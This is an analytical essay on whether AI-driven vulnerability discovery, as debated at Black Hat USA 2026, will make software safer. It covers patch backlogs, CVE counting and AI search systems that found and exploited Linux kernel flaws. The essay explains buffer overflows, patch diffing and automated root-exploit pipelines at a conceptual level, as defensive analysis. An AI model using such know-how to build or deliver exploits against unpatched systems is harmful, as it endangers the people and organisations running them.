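# Will AI-driven vulnerability discovery make software safer? The question raised at Black Hat USA 2026

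## The question raised at Black Hat USA 2026 and the argument behind it

AI-driven vulnerability discovery is the use of AI models to search software for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Security researchers have done this work by hand, or with simpler automatic tools, for decades. In 2026, AI models made it so much faster that software makers had more flaws to repair than ever before. Specialists disagree about whether this will make software safer. Some argue that old software has a limited number of flaws, that AI will find most of them, and that programs will be safer once their makers have repaired them. Others expect AI to keep finding flaws faster than anyone can deal with them, and attackers to exploit the ones left unrepaired.

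Much of the talk at Black Hat USA 2026 was about this disagreement. Black Hat USA is the yearly Las Vegas event in a series of computer-security conferences that began in 1997. The 2026 edition was scheduled for 1 to 6 August at the Mandalay Bay convention centre, with four days of training followed by two days with more than a hundred peer-reviewed talks. Attendance reportedly passed 23,000, according to S&P Global's *Black Hat and DEF CON Security Conferences* (2026), a podcast episode with two analysts who went. AI came up in almost every conversation. Geller (2026), in *How AI anxieties dominated the summer's big cybersecurity conference*, reports that everyone wanted to know what AI would do to their business, but few people had clear answers.

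Two keynote speeches matter most here. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026) reports that David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president of AI security, argued on Wednesday 5 August that defenders have long relied on serious flaws being rare, and that because of AI they no longer are. Yan Shoshitaishvili, an associate professor of computer science at Arizona State University, spoke on Thursday morning about the search for vulnerabilities that he and his undergraduates had run with AI models. He has taught tens of thousands of students to hack, according to his biography in DEF CON's *Introduction to Linux Kernel Security*.

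Weston spoke about the cost of an attack, Shoshitaishvili about ways of finding flaws, and the government officials on the panels about the backlog of repairs. Nobody staged a debate between optimists and pessimists, and commentators connected the speakers' remarks afterwards.

One of them was Tony Anscombe, chief security evangelist (roughly, a public spokesman) at ESET, a Slovak seller of antivirus and other security software. He wrote a short article about Shoshitaishvili's keynote for ESET's news site, WeLiveSecurity. The site's *Tony Anscombe* page lists the article under his byline, dated 13 August 2026, with the headline *Black Hat USA 2026: Will vulnerability discovery eventually decline in the AI era?* A subheading adds a second question, whether the surge in discovery will make future software safer, and Anscombe treats the two questions as if they were the same.

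The article is one commentator's reflection on a speech he heard, published on the site of a company that sells security products. He presents no data of his own. The article deserves attention because he spells out both an argument that others at the time mostly alluded to and the main worry about it.

Forrester (2026), a research and advisory firm, posed the same choice in its recap of the conference. Its analysts asked whether the industry is heading for a "vulnerability apocalypse" (or "vulnpocalypse") or clearing a backlog of flaws that AI can now find easily. By "backlog" they mean old flaws that have been in software all along. Security teams also use the word more narrowly, for flaws that have been found but not fixed, which is the more useful sense below.

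Discoveries would jump at first under either of Forrester's two possibilities, whether AI is working through a limited supply of old flaws or the flood is permanent. The surge of 2026 alone therefore cannot show which is happening. The difference would appear later, when discoveries in a given program either dwindle or keep coming. Both possibilities could also be partly true, since clearing out thirty years of old flaws might take long enough, and hurt enough, to feel like an apocalypse to the people doing it. Forrester argues that the choice matters less than it seems, because neither more findings nor more machine-written repairs make anyone safer unless organisations know what to fix and whether the fix worked.

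### One invented flaw, from the line of code to the attack

The argument depends on a few terms that Anscombe mostly leaves undefined. They are easiest to follow through a single invented example.

In 2014 a programmer is writing a program that displays photographs. Each photo file contains a caption, and just before the caption a number that gives its length. The programmer sets aside enough memory for 64 characters. The next line of code copies the caption into that space, taking as many characters as the number in the file dictates:

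`memcpy(caption, file_data, length);`

The code never checks that the length is 64 or less. This missing check is a **bug**, a mistake in a program that makes it behave wrongly. Nobody notices because real captions are short.

Now suppose that a file arrives with a caption of 5,000 characters. The extra characters overwrite whatever the program keeps next to the caption in memory, and the viewer crashes. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to overwrite the address that determines which instruction the computer runs next, so that the viewer runs instructions hidden in the photograph. The bug is therefore also a **vulnerability** (or "flaw"), meaning a bug that an attacker can use to do something they should not be able to do. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. If the viewer printed dates in the wrong order, for example, that would annoy users but would not help an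 attacker.

Twelve years later, a researcher uses an AI model to examine the viewer's code, and the model flags the copying step. She builds a test photograph that crashes the program, works out the cause, drafts a repair and sends all of this privately to the maker. She agrees to publish nothing until a fix is out or 90 days have passed. This arrangement is called **coordinated disclosure**, or responsible disclosure, the term Anscombe uses. The maker's staff reproduce the crash, decide that it is serious, and obtain a **CVE** (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) for it, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Then they write a **patch**, a change to the program meant to remove the vulnerability. Here it is one added line that rejects any caption longer than 64 characters.

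The maker releases the patched version and the CVE entry on the same day. A home user's laptop installs the update overnight and is no longer exposed to the flaw. A hospital also runs the viewer, but its IT department wants to test the new version first, because the viewer passes pictures to the patient-records system and an update once broke that link. It runs the test seven weeks later.

During those seven weeks anyone can compare the old version with the new one, see the added check, and infer what happens without it. An attacker does this and produces an **exploit**, a working method or program for attacking through a vulnerability. Here the exploit is a photograph, which the attacker emails to the hospital's staff. The flaw is now an **n-day** for the hospital, meaning a vulnerability that is already public, usually has a patch, and is still open on machines that run the old version.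 The *n* is the number of days since it became public. If the attacker had found the missing check a few months earlier, before a patch existed, the same photograph would have exploited a **zero-day**, a vulnerability that attackers use before a patch is available.

The patch and public notice that followed the discovery protected the laptop, but for seven weeks they left the hospital in more danger than before, because the attacker could learn from them where to look.

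### The optimistic argument in five premises

Anscombe writes that people have needed a lot of time and money to look for vulnerabilities, and have produced a steady stream of discoveries that grew from year to year. He suggests that it grew because there were more researchers, more software, and more motivation from bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. In his view, people could never have found every vulnerability in thirty years' worth of programs, but AI removes that limit. He therefore thinks discovery may be heading for a peak, followed by "a meadow of peace and calm".

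There is a sensible mechanism in this. As long as skilled labour is scarce, the number of flaws found in a year mostly reflects how many people were looking, and it reveals little about how many flaws are left. Once looking is cheap, the number that are left becomes the limit, and the yearly count should fall as they run out. Oil wells and gold rushes have followed a similar curve. But a peak in discovery is some distance from safer software, and getting from one to the other takes more steps than Anscombe writes down. In full, the argument has five premises:

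1. The stock of vulnerabilities in existing software (all those present at a given time, found or not) is finite, and AI can get near the end of it.
2. What AI finds gets reported, and the makers fix it correctly.
3. The fixes reach users before attackers profit from the flaws.
4. Developers use the same AI to clean new software before they release it.
5. Better models turn up ever fewer additional flaws.

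The stock of vulnerabilities at the end of a year equals the stock at the start, minus the flaws that makers correctly repaired, plus those introduced by new code and faulty repairs. Suppose a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities. If its makers repair 300 a year and introduce 50, the stock shrinks by 250 a year and is gone in four years. If they repair 300 and introduce 300, the stock stays at 1,000, even though the makers can report hundreds of repairs every year. Faster discovery doesn't help by itself. If AI finds 900 flaws in a year and the makers can still repair only 300, the other 600 are known but remain in the program.

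Anscombe's first premise, which he states explicitly but cautiously, is that AI-assisted discovery "could potentially reach the end of the catalogue at some stage". The number of vulnerabilities is trivially finite, because every program has a finite length. His premise makes the stronger claim that there are few enough to work through at a bearable cost, but he doesn't estimate how many there are.

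He also states the fourth. He concedes that new software appears all the time, but argues that it is logical to expect any development team to run the available AI over its code before release, and that as models improve, "virtually flaw-free software could become a reality". This is a claim about what would be sensible for teams to do, and he does not discuss whether they will do it when they face deadlines and token bills.

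Anscombe states only half of the fifth premise. After the end of the catalogue, he writes, new discoveries would come only from improvements to the model. This concedes that the "end" is only the point at which a particular model stops finding things, and a better model may start again. For discoveries to stay rare, each improvement has to yield less than the one before, and he never says that it will. The keynote he was writing about gives some reason for doubt, since the Arizona State team found more flaws each time it improved its set-up. Anscombe explains this by saying that AI is still in a learning phase. He may well be right, since early improvements to a new method often bring large gains and later ones small gains. But this is still an assumption, and the results he had heard about at Black Hat came from the early period of large gains.

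His argument also depends on repairs being correct and arriving in time, neither of which he asserts. Without both, AI only produces a longer list of known holes. In the photo viewer example, suppose the maker's patch limits the length of captions, but the program copies photo *titles* in the same careless way and nobody checks. The CVE entry now lists a patch, but an attacker can still get in through the title. Or suppose the patch is perfect, but the hospital installs it after the attack. Tom Uren, a columnist, focuses on this last problem. Risky Bulletin's *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in* summarises his argument that a "cleansing blast of AI" will help only a few, because most companies rarely apply security updates and the extra discoveries mainly give attackers more to work with.

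AI discovery can do some good even if none of the five premises holds everywhere. A browser that updates itself on a billion machines comes close to satisfying the delivery premise, while a factory controller that nobody has touched since 2011 falls far short. The optimistic argument could therefore succeed for the browser and fail for the controller. A failure of repair would undermine the argument more generally, because every other step would then operate on flaws that remain unfixed.

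### The worry in the same article

Anscombe says one obstacle to reaching the meadow was that Shoshitaishvili's team was finding vulnerabilities faster than it could report them. Each report, like the one the researcher sent to the maker of the photo viewer, takes work because it contains detailed research and a proposed fix. The team also thought responsible disclosure was already broken, because disclosure often increases the risk, as it did for the hospital.

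Installing patches on live systems was a strain on many security teams even before the surge, Anscombe notes, and by July Microsoft's monthly batches had grown to several times their size in the spring. He fears a breaking point at which teams must either fall behind, which leaves more software unpatched and gives criminals more openings, or install patches without testing them, which may stop other programs from working. The hospital took seven weeks over a single patch. With forty in a month, its IT department would have to let the backlog grow or put the patient records at risk by skipping tests.

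Officials at the conference shared this worry. Michael Duffy, the acting chief information security officer of the US federal government, told a panel that unrepaired vulnerabilities were piling up "higher than they've ever been stacked before", according to E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*. US and British officials expected a "rocky" few years. The US government had already set up a clearing house, Gold Eagle, to coordinate finding and fixing flaws. In a companion piece of 12 August, WeLiveSecurity's *AI is racing ahead of cybersecurity controls* (2026), Anscombe describes another panel, where the representative of CISA, the US agency for civilian cybersecurity, called for "ruthless prioritization". Anscombe agreed. That means deciding which flaws will have to wait, perhaps indefinitely, so in recommending it for the present he assumes that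 repair will not keep up with discovery.

The worry and the hope could both be right, since a few bad years could come before the calm. But the calm depends on repair eventually catching up, and Anscombe does not explain in the hopeful half of the article how it would. He moves from overwhelmed security teams to the optimistic view by announcing that he will "adopt an optimistic mindset", and then writes about finding flaws and avoiding new ones. He does not return to the reports that nobody had time to write or the patches that nobody had time to test.

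He concedes that the prospect of very few new discoveries could be "just a dream, or my misplaced optimism". His conclusion is hard to test because he gives no date for the peak and no figure for "very few". His premises are easier to check, because people can count the reports waiting for a fix, the patches that fail and the machines still running the old version.

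## Why fewer bugs, fewer disclosures and fewer attacks are different outcomes

People who call software "safer" may mean that it contains fewer vulnerabilities, that researchers and software makers disclose fewer flaws each month, or that the backlog of found but unfixed flaws is shorter. They may also mean that attackers do less harm, stealing less data and locking fewer hospitals out of their records. Anscombe's hopeful ending, in which people find very few new vulnerabilities, describes only a drop in disclosures.

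Any of these can rise while another falls. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how the company used Anthropic's Mythos and other AI models to find and fix an unprecedented number of old security bugs in its browser. Disclosures went up and, if the fixes were sound, the number of remaining bugs went down. Disclosures can also drop while the number of bugs stays the same. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013), a Black Hat USA paper by two maintainers of vulnerability databases, mentions a researcher who had published many flaws in industrial control software. He stopped because keeping them private gave his new business an advantage, which did not make the factories any safer.

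A software maker can clear its backlog of bug reports by stopping its search for flaws. Its team works through the old reports and few new ones arrive, but the number of undiscovered flaws grows with every release.

Harm depends only loosely on the other three, because one well-placed flaw can be enough for an attacker. In late 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a small logging component. Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, recalls that nearly every organisation's systems contained it, often without the defenders knowing, and that attackers exploited it with immense success. The flaw added only one entry to the CVE catalogue. Harm can also fall while the number of flaws stays the same. If the hospital from the earlier example opened emailed photographs only on an isolated computer, the booby-trapped picture would do little damage.

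### How the stock changes

The rule for the stock, introduced above, fits on one line:

*stock next year = stock now − flaws fixed + flaws added by new code + flaws added by faulty fixes*

The last two terms add up to the inflow, and the stock of flaws falls only when fixes exceed that inflow. A patch that fails to close its hole counts as both a fix and a new flaw, so it leaves the stock unchanged.

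Someone usually has to find a flaw before it can be fixed, but deleting an old feature removes every flaw in its code, including those nobody had found, and produces no disclosures.

In a hypothetical example, a product starts with 1,000 undiscovered flaws. Each year, AI finds 40% of the flaws that are still undiscovered, and the maker's team can fix up to 300. At the end of each year, new code adds 60 flaws and faulty fixes add 30.

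In year 1 the AI finds 400 flaws. The team fixes 300 and the other 100 wait. Another 600 flaws remain unfound, and the 90 new ones bring that to 690, so the stock, including the 100 waiting, is 790. In year 2 the AI finds 40% of the 690, which is 276. With the 100 left over, the team has 376 to fix. It fixes 300 and carries 76 forward. In year 3 a better model finds 80% of the unfound flaws instead of 40%.

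| Year | Found | Fixed | Added | Backlog at year's end | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 90 | 100 | 790 |
| 2 | 276 | 300 | 90 | 76 | 580 |
| 3 (better model) | 403 | 300 | 90 | 179 | 370 |

Suppose the maker discloses each flaw soon after the AI finds it. Outsiders would see disclosures peak, drop by almost a third, and then jump to a new record, even though the stock of flaws fell by 210 every year. They might wrongly conclude at the end of year 2 that the surge was over, and a year later that the software was getting worse. A rise or fall in disclosures is therefore no evidence that software is getting worse or running out of flaws.

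If the maker published flaws only after fixing them, outsiders would see 300 disclosures in each of the three years. That count would measure how fast the team fixes flaws and would not show what the AI was finding.

The backlog is more worrying. Between years 2 and 3 the stock of flaws falls by more than a third, but the number found and not yet fixed more than doubles, to 179. An attacker with access to the same model can probably find many of these too. Some may also leak, or become public when a researcher's disclosure deadline runs out. A flaw that neither side can find does no damage for now. The product could therefore be more dangerous to use in year 3 than in year 2 despite having far fewer flaws, depending mostly on who else has the better model.

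The same example shows where disclosures would settle if the model kept finding 80% of the flaws and one fix in ten were still faulty. Once the backlog cleared, discoveries would fall towards about 67 a year and stay there, because new code would still add 60 flaws a year and repairs about 7. Discoveries would fall further only if developers wrote fewer flaws.

Now suppose the same team fixes only 80 flaws a year, and 8 of those fixes are faulty. Everything else stays the same, including the better model in year 3.

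| Year | Found | Fixed | Added | Backlog at year's end | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 80 | 68 | 320 | 988 |
| 2 | 267 | 80 | 68 | 507 | 976 |
| 3 (better model) | 375 | 80 | 68 | 802 | 964 |

The AI finds nearly as many flaws as before, 1,042 over three years against 1,079. But the number of flaws in the product falls by only 12 a year, and clearing them all at that pace would take more than 80 years. At the end of year 3, 964 flaws remain, and the maker already knows of 802 of them. If the team fixed only 60 flaws a year, the total would grow however good the AI was.

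This crude example treats all flaws as equally easy to find and equally dangerous. It also keeps the team's capacity the same every year, although AI may help with repairs too, and it leaves out machines that still run older versions.

### Why CVE counts are a poor measure

Nobody can observe a real product's stock of bugs, and few makers publish their backlog. Public debate therefore relies on CVE counts, which are free to download and go back decades. At best, these counts record the vulnerabilities that people have found and chosen to catalogue. Cybersecurity Compass' *Vulnpocalypse Confirmed* illustrates this with a fully patched server that somebody switches off and locks away for three months. When it is switched back on, it has several critical vulnerabilities listed against it, although none of its files have changed.

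Vulnerability counts depend on how bugs are grouped. Christey and Martin pointed out that one database may give ten vulnerabilities a single number while another gives them ten. In a large recent case, Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 150 has only 41 CVE entries because three of them are bundles, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* reports that the bundles cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs. If Mozilla had given every bug its own number, the release would have added about 350 entries to the catalogue.

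Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, moved in the opposite direction. heise online's *Linux* recounts that for decades they cared little about CVEs and sometimes removed the numbers from the descriptions of their patches to hide that the patches concerned security. In February 2024 they took over the numbering of kernel flaws. *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* (Jones, 2024) explains that Jones and two colleagues read every change to the stable versions and gave a number to any fix that might matter for security. They don't try to pick out the serious flaws, because the kernel runs on so many kinds of device that a flaw out of reach on one may be easy to exploit on another. In the first four months this produced 863 CVEs from 16,514 changes.

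The number of kernel CVEs then rose sharply, although the code was no worse. Jones adds that companies that installed only the fixes with CVE numbers had been missing hundreds of other security fixes, so the old, low count had been falsely reassuring. Critics think the new count is too high, and both complaints can be fair. Brian Martin, co-author of the 2013 paper, writing as jericho (2026) in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?*, objects that the kernel team knowingly assigns CVE numbers to some bugs that are not vulnerabilities.

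Such differences distort comparisons between products the most. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel's CVE team, counted 2,309 CVEs for Linux in the first half of 2026 and 284 for one version of Windows 10. These counts don't show that Linux has eight times as many flaws, since he says most commercial makers submit only the flaws they consider serious. He is hardly neutral, but his team's own rules make the comparison meaningless even if he is wrong about other makers' rules.

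Changes in who assigns CVE numbers can change the worldwide total. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) examined why the catalogue grew 46% faster than forecast between January and April. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, published 4,313 CVEs in those months, up from 785 a year earlier, largely by numbering existing advisories that had no CVE. VulnCheck, a security company that numbers flaws nobody else has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Together they published 4,339 more CVEs than a year earlier. The whole catalogue grew by about 4,300 over the same period, according to the monthly table in *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from the AI research group Epoch AI, so increases and decreases elsewhere roughly cancelled out.

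Gamblin concluded in early May that this was "not a vulnerability explosion". He has a good case for the spring. But his revised forecast for October was 5,784 CVEs, assuming the new habits continued, and Epoch AI counts 17,004. Catching up on old paperwork at the spring rate cannot explain a gap that large.

Other entries do not represent separate flaws. jericho compares the 48,175 CVEs published in 2025 with the 44,146 vulnerabilities that VulnDB, a commercial database, recorded for that year. VulnDB includes every CVE and many flaws without one, so its count should be higher. Some of the surplus CVEs belong to flaws disclosed in earlier years. Others are duplicates that researchers collect by requesting a new CVE number for each slightly altered copy of the same hobby program.

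The catalogue also omits many flaws. Google's threat researchers warn that cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE, as Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. These fixes make customers safer but don't change any public count. Epoch AI points out that flaws researchers have found but not yet disclosed are missing too, and Anthropic says its Project Glasswing alone has found more than 10,000 serious ones. Much of the world's backlog may therefore be missing from the data people use to judge whether the flood of vulnerabilities is easing.

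Even simple totals need checking because sources disagree. Krebs (2026), in *A Record-Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026*, reported that Microsoft's monthly batch fixed nearly 200 flaws. WeLiveSecurity gives 571 for the same month, of which only 208 were Microsoft's own. Anscombe lists 169 for April, so June's total was either more than three times as large or less than a quarter larger, depending on which June figure is used. Anscombe doesn't say how April's flaws were counted. Worldwide totals also differ. Google's researchers, in Markovic's account, found that monthly disclosures doubled between January and August 2026, from 5,045 to 10,740. Epoch AI found that they nearly tripled, from 4,275 to 12,252. Epoch AI counts by the date of publication in the catalogue, and makers amend records afterwards, which may explain some of the difference.

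Counting only severe flaws doesn't reliably remove the padding, because severity scores can be inconsistent or missing. Severity usually means a score from 0 to 10 on a standard scale called CVSS, and scorers disagree. Mondoo's *State of Vulnerabilities 2026* cites one flaw that the US agency CISA scored 9.8 and IBM scored 4.4. The kernel team doesn't score its flaws because it considers a number without context misleading, and 85% of the kernel CVEs from 2025 had no score. An analyst who keeps only entries scored above 7 would discard those unscored flaws along with the trivial ones.

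Counts of the flaws that attackers have used are a closer measure of harm. By Dontje's figures, they rose 37% in a year when CVEs rose 105%, which is some reason not to treat the surge in CVEs as a measure of danger. But these counts also depend partly on which flaws get CVE numbers, because an attack on a flaw without one is easy to leave out. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* finds that the jump in exploited CVEs from 2024 onwards closely matches when three security firms began numbering flaws in add-ons for WordPress, the website software, on a large scale. Attackers may have been exploiting such flaws before they were numbered.

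The safest comparison is within one project, over a period when its counting rules stayed the same. It includes the number of flaws found, the number of fixes and the length of the backlog.

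## How AI systems find vulnerabilities and how many they are finding

Until recently, the main automatic way to search a program for vulnerabilities was **fuzzing**. A fuzzer repeatedly runs the program on random or randomly altered input and watches for crashes. To test the photo viewer described earlier, it would take ordinary photographs, change parts of them at random and open the altered copies in the viewer, perhaps thousands of times a minute. Eventually it would change the number that gives the length of the caption, and the viewer would crash.

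Fuzzing takes little human effort because it requires no knowledge of the program, but a simple check can slow it down. If the viewer read captions only in files that contain a particular four-byte marker, a fuzzer guessing blindly at 1,000 files a second would need about 50 days to try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values. Better fuzzers get past many such checks by keeping the inputs that reach new parts of the program and building on those. They still mostly detect flaws that make a program crash. A fuzzer would probably miss a flaw that lets one customer of a photo-sharing website open another's private album by changing a number in the web address, because nothing crashes.

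A language model can start from the source code, the text that programmers write. In the viewer's code, it reads the line that copies the caption and finds no length check. Another part of the program might already reject long captions, so the model looks through the files that lead to this line. If it finds no check there either, it makes a test photograph with a very long caption and opens it in a copy of the viewer on an isolated machine. A crash confirms the flaw. If the viewer carries on normally, the model revises the test or drops the idea.

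Early users of this method often left out the test. In 2025, according to the security research site Nebelwelt, people mostly told a chatbot to find bugs in a given file and write a report. Newer models work as agents that run tools, look at the results and try again. The older approach could also succeed. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes finding a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code with OpenAI's o3 model and no tools.

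Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, got much further with a method that was hardly more complicated. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay by a former professional bug hunter, describes how Carlini asked Claude to look for a vulnerability once for every file in a project, starting from a different file each time. He then gave each report back to the model and asked whether the flaw was real. Repeating the search helps because the model's answers vary and each new starting point leads it through the code by a different route. Nearly all the reports that passed the check were correct, and Carlini's team collected 500 confirmed serious flaws with Claude Opus 4.6. The high share of correct reports doesn't indicate how many flaws every run missed.

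### The Arizona State experiment

A model's **harness** is the software and workflow around it, which gives the model tools, divides up the task and checks the results. Carlini's harness was a short script, and specialists disagree about how much a better harness helps. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* takes his success as a sign that training data and computing power matter far more than specialised tools. A friend of the writer's who works at a large software company disagreed, and expected people who can combine models with program-analysis tools to keep an advantage.

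The harness may matter in a big program because, according to a talk abstract from the conference organiser SecWest, models get worse at auditing code as they take in more of it at once, even when they could still hold more. The speakers built a system that compresses the model's earlier reasoning and keeps unrelated material apart. In their own tests, it found substantially more vulnerabilities than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

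The Arizona State team faced the same question with the Linux kernel. Shoshitaishvili presented the results in his keynote, "Vulnerability Research in the Agentic Age" (the title given in *Black Hat preview*, a podcast notice). According to WeLiveSecurity, he started from a June 2026 Washington Post article reporting that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had discovered 479 vulnerabilities in the kernel. His team used that number as a benchmark. With earlier generations of OpenAI's GPT models, the team had found only about 300.

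The team attributed the difference to the workflows around Mythos, so it built similar ones around three GPT models, and the total rose to about 600. It then trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities, and the total reached about 1,000. Known flaws are useful as patterns because programmers repeat their mistakes, as with the photo viewer's captions and titles.

The team more than tripled its count and ended with twice the benchmark, apparently without moving to a newer generation of model. This is good evidence that the harness matters a great deal, but weaker evidence of how much each change contributed. Anscombe does not say whether the three GPT models were the same ones as in the first round, or how much computing time each round used, and three models together should find more than a single model would. If "trained" means that the team altered the models themselves,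 rather than just giving them examples to read, part of the last gain came from better models.

His account also leaves out how the team confirmed the flaws and how much the searches' results overlapped. The number of distinct flaws could be anywhere from about 1,000, if each search found everything the smaller ones had, to nearly 2,400, if no two searches found the same flaw.

The overlap would allow a rough estimate of how many flaws both sides missed, if the Mythos search and the team's last round were independent and all the flaws were equally easy to find. Under those assumptions, if 400 of Mythos's 479 flaws were also among the team's 1,000, the team had found about 84% of the kernel's flaws, and the total was roughly 1,200. If only 100 were, the team had found about 21%, and the total was roughly 4,800. Real searches are not independent, since similar models tend to find the same flaws,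 so the true total would probably be higher in both cases. The published totals are consistent with either overlap, so the team's 1,000 flaws cannot be used to estimate how many the kernel contained.

Some signs suggest that AI searches of the Linux kernel overlap heavily. Risky Bulletin reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that most of the AI-found bugs were duplicates. But the flaws that many people report are probably the easy ones to find, so we can infer little from their overlap about the hard ones.

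### OpenAI's two searches of the kernel

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* gave much more detail about what was counted in a later search of the kernel. An automatic system had found 948 vulnerabilities, each of which would let someone with an ordinary account gain the powers of "root", the account with full control of a Linux machine. An attacker needs some access to the machine first, so such flaws are less dangerous on their own than ones that anybody on the internet can use.

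The system divides the work among several groups of AI agents. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes scouts that choose promising parts of the kernel and analysts that read them for suspicious logic. Other agents then try to reproduce each suspected flaw on an isolated virtual machine, and a further group tries to turn it into a working exploit. The system also drafts patches, which people review. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the numbers at each stage:

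| Stage of the October run | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws examined | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced on an isolated machine | 1,724 |
| Working exploits that gave full control | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

OpenAI could have announced any of the last three numbers as its result. The agents failed to reproduce a quarter of the suspected flaws, although some of those may be real flaws that they tested badly. More than 200 of the exploits were variants of others. The agents also built 291 demonstrations of flaws that leak information, a lesser kind of harm that the figure of 948 does not include.

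This makes it hard to compare OpenAI's total of 948 with Arizona State's 1,000. OpenAI counted only flaws that its agents had exploited to gain full control on a standard version of Linux with its usual protections switched on. The students' 1,000 may include many that would not pass that test.

OpenAI's earlier result is a fairer comparison. In July its researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, and found 166 flaws of this kind for about $514,000. The October run used an unreleased model specialised in security and cost $1.21 million. OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much and found 5.7 times as many flaws, so the average cost per flaw fell from about $3,100 to $1,279. OpenAI may also have improved the harness between July and October, but the result fits the essay's claim that stronger models make a large difference.

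It also shows that a search can find far fewer flaws than exist. The July search found 166 flaws of this kind in the kernel. Three months later, after the kernel's developers had made many more repairs, OpenAI found 948. Programmers are unlikely to have introduced most of these during the summer, so the July search probably missed at least four out of five.

By the end of the ten days of searching and analysis, 61 of the 948 flaws had fixes in the kernel, another 43 had patches on the way, and 299 were under public discussion. Linux developers did some of this work independently, so other people had evidently found some of the same flaws. Adding OpenAI's 948 to everyone else's totals would count those flaws twice.

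### NOVA's search of 3,915 projects

The kernel is among the most closely studied programs in the world, so results from it may not carry over to ordinary software. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, searched much more widely with an automatic system called NOVA. In two months it examined 3,915 open-source projects and confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities, according to Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026). That is an average of 3.6 per project. About 5,600 of the vulnerabilities (39.7%) were rated high or critical in severity.

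NOVA reads a project's code and history to find possible flaws. For each one, it builds a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real, and runs it in a clean environment so that leftovers from earlier attempts cannot distort the result. It then prepares a patch and a report for the project's maintainers.

A working demonstration is much better proof than a model's opinion, but it doesn't settle whether the maintainers would consider the behaviour a vulnerability. Many open-source projects are components that other programs use, and a component may do something dangerous when a program passes it bad data. Its maintainers can reply that the program should have checked the data first. Virtualization Review does not report how many of the 14,090 findings maintainers had accepted, so the number is best read as Palo Alto Networks' own count.

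The company also found that 99.4% of the flaws had not been reported before. Developers usually fix the flaws they hear about, so a search of current code will turn up mostly unreported ones, however thorough earlier researchers were.

According to the company, 92% of the flaws were problems of logic or meaning that ordinary fuzzing has trouble detecting. They include broken access controls, like the photo website that shows one customer another's album. If this is right, NOVA was finding kinds of flaws that earlier automatic searches had mostly missed. Even projects that have run fuzzers for years could then expect many new reports when someone first searches them with an AI system.

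### The number of fixes in 2026

Most users encounter these discoveries as patches. WeLiveSecurity lists the sizes of Microsoft's monthly patch batches from April to July, and Risky Bulletin reports two other large batches for July.

| 2026 | Maker or project | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April | Microsoft | 169 |
| May | Microsoft | 118 |
| June | Microsoft | 571, of which 208 its own |
| July | Microsoft | 622 |
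| Start of July | Google Chrome | 433 |
| Three days in July | Linux kernel | 442 |

The July figures are close to other counts. Risky Bulletin counted 620 Microsoft vulnerabilities, while WeLiveSecurity counted 622. A discussion on a public security mailing list was titled "432 Linux kernel CVEs", while the press reported 442.

A bigger problem is that neither source separates Microsoft's own flaws from the rest of its July batch, so the change from June to July could be small or very large. Microsoft's Edge browser also shares its open-source core with Google's Chrome, so some flaws may appear in both companies' lists, and adding the batches together could count them twice.

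The size of a batch also depends on how often a company releases updates. Risky Bulletin reports that Oracle, which makes business software, went from quarterly to monthly security updates, and Adobe went from monthly to twice-monthly. Both companies cited the rise of AI discovery. Under the new schedule, an Oracle batch a third as large as before would mean the company is fixing flaws at the same rate.

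### Which of these flaws AI found

The evidence that AI found these flaws varies from batch to batch. Risky Bulletin notes that AI's role in the kernel's July batch was "not confirmed", but considers it likely because Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, had been giving security firms and researchers access to powerful models for months. Most of the 442 flaws were of low severity. Google says it has used its own security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to find bugs in Chrome, but that doesn't show how many of the 433 came from the model. It is reasonable to presume that AI contributed to Microsoft's totals, though mainly because of the timing.

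AI's role is clear in other cases. Mozilla credits Mythos with finding the 271 Firefox bugs. AI systems also found OpenAI's 948 kernel flaws and NOVA's 14,090, although many of these had not yet appeared in any software maker's list of fixes when the companies announced them.

AI has also found flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. The security company Nebula Security used its AI platform, VEGA, to find GhostLock, a Linux kernel flaw dating from 2011 (Whittaker, 2026, *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*). It let an ordinary user take full control of a machine in about five seconds, and the company's exploit worked 97% of the time. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, Carlini used Claude Code to find several kernel flaws that attackers could exploit remotely, a type he had never found by himself. One had been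 there for 23 years. Anthropic reports that many of the flaws Mythos finds are ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

These cases leave little doubt that AI can find serious flaws that people missed for decades. It is unclear what share of the monthly totals comes from AI, because CVE records don't have to name the tool used to find a flaw.

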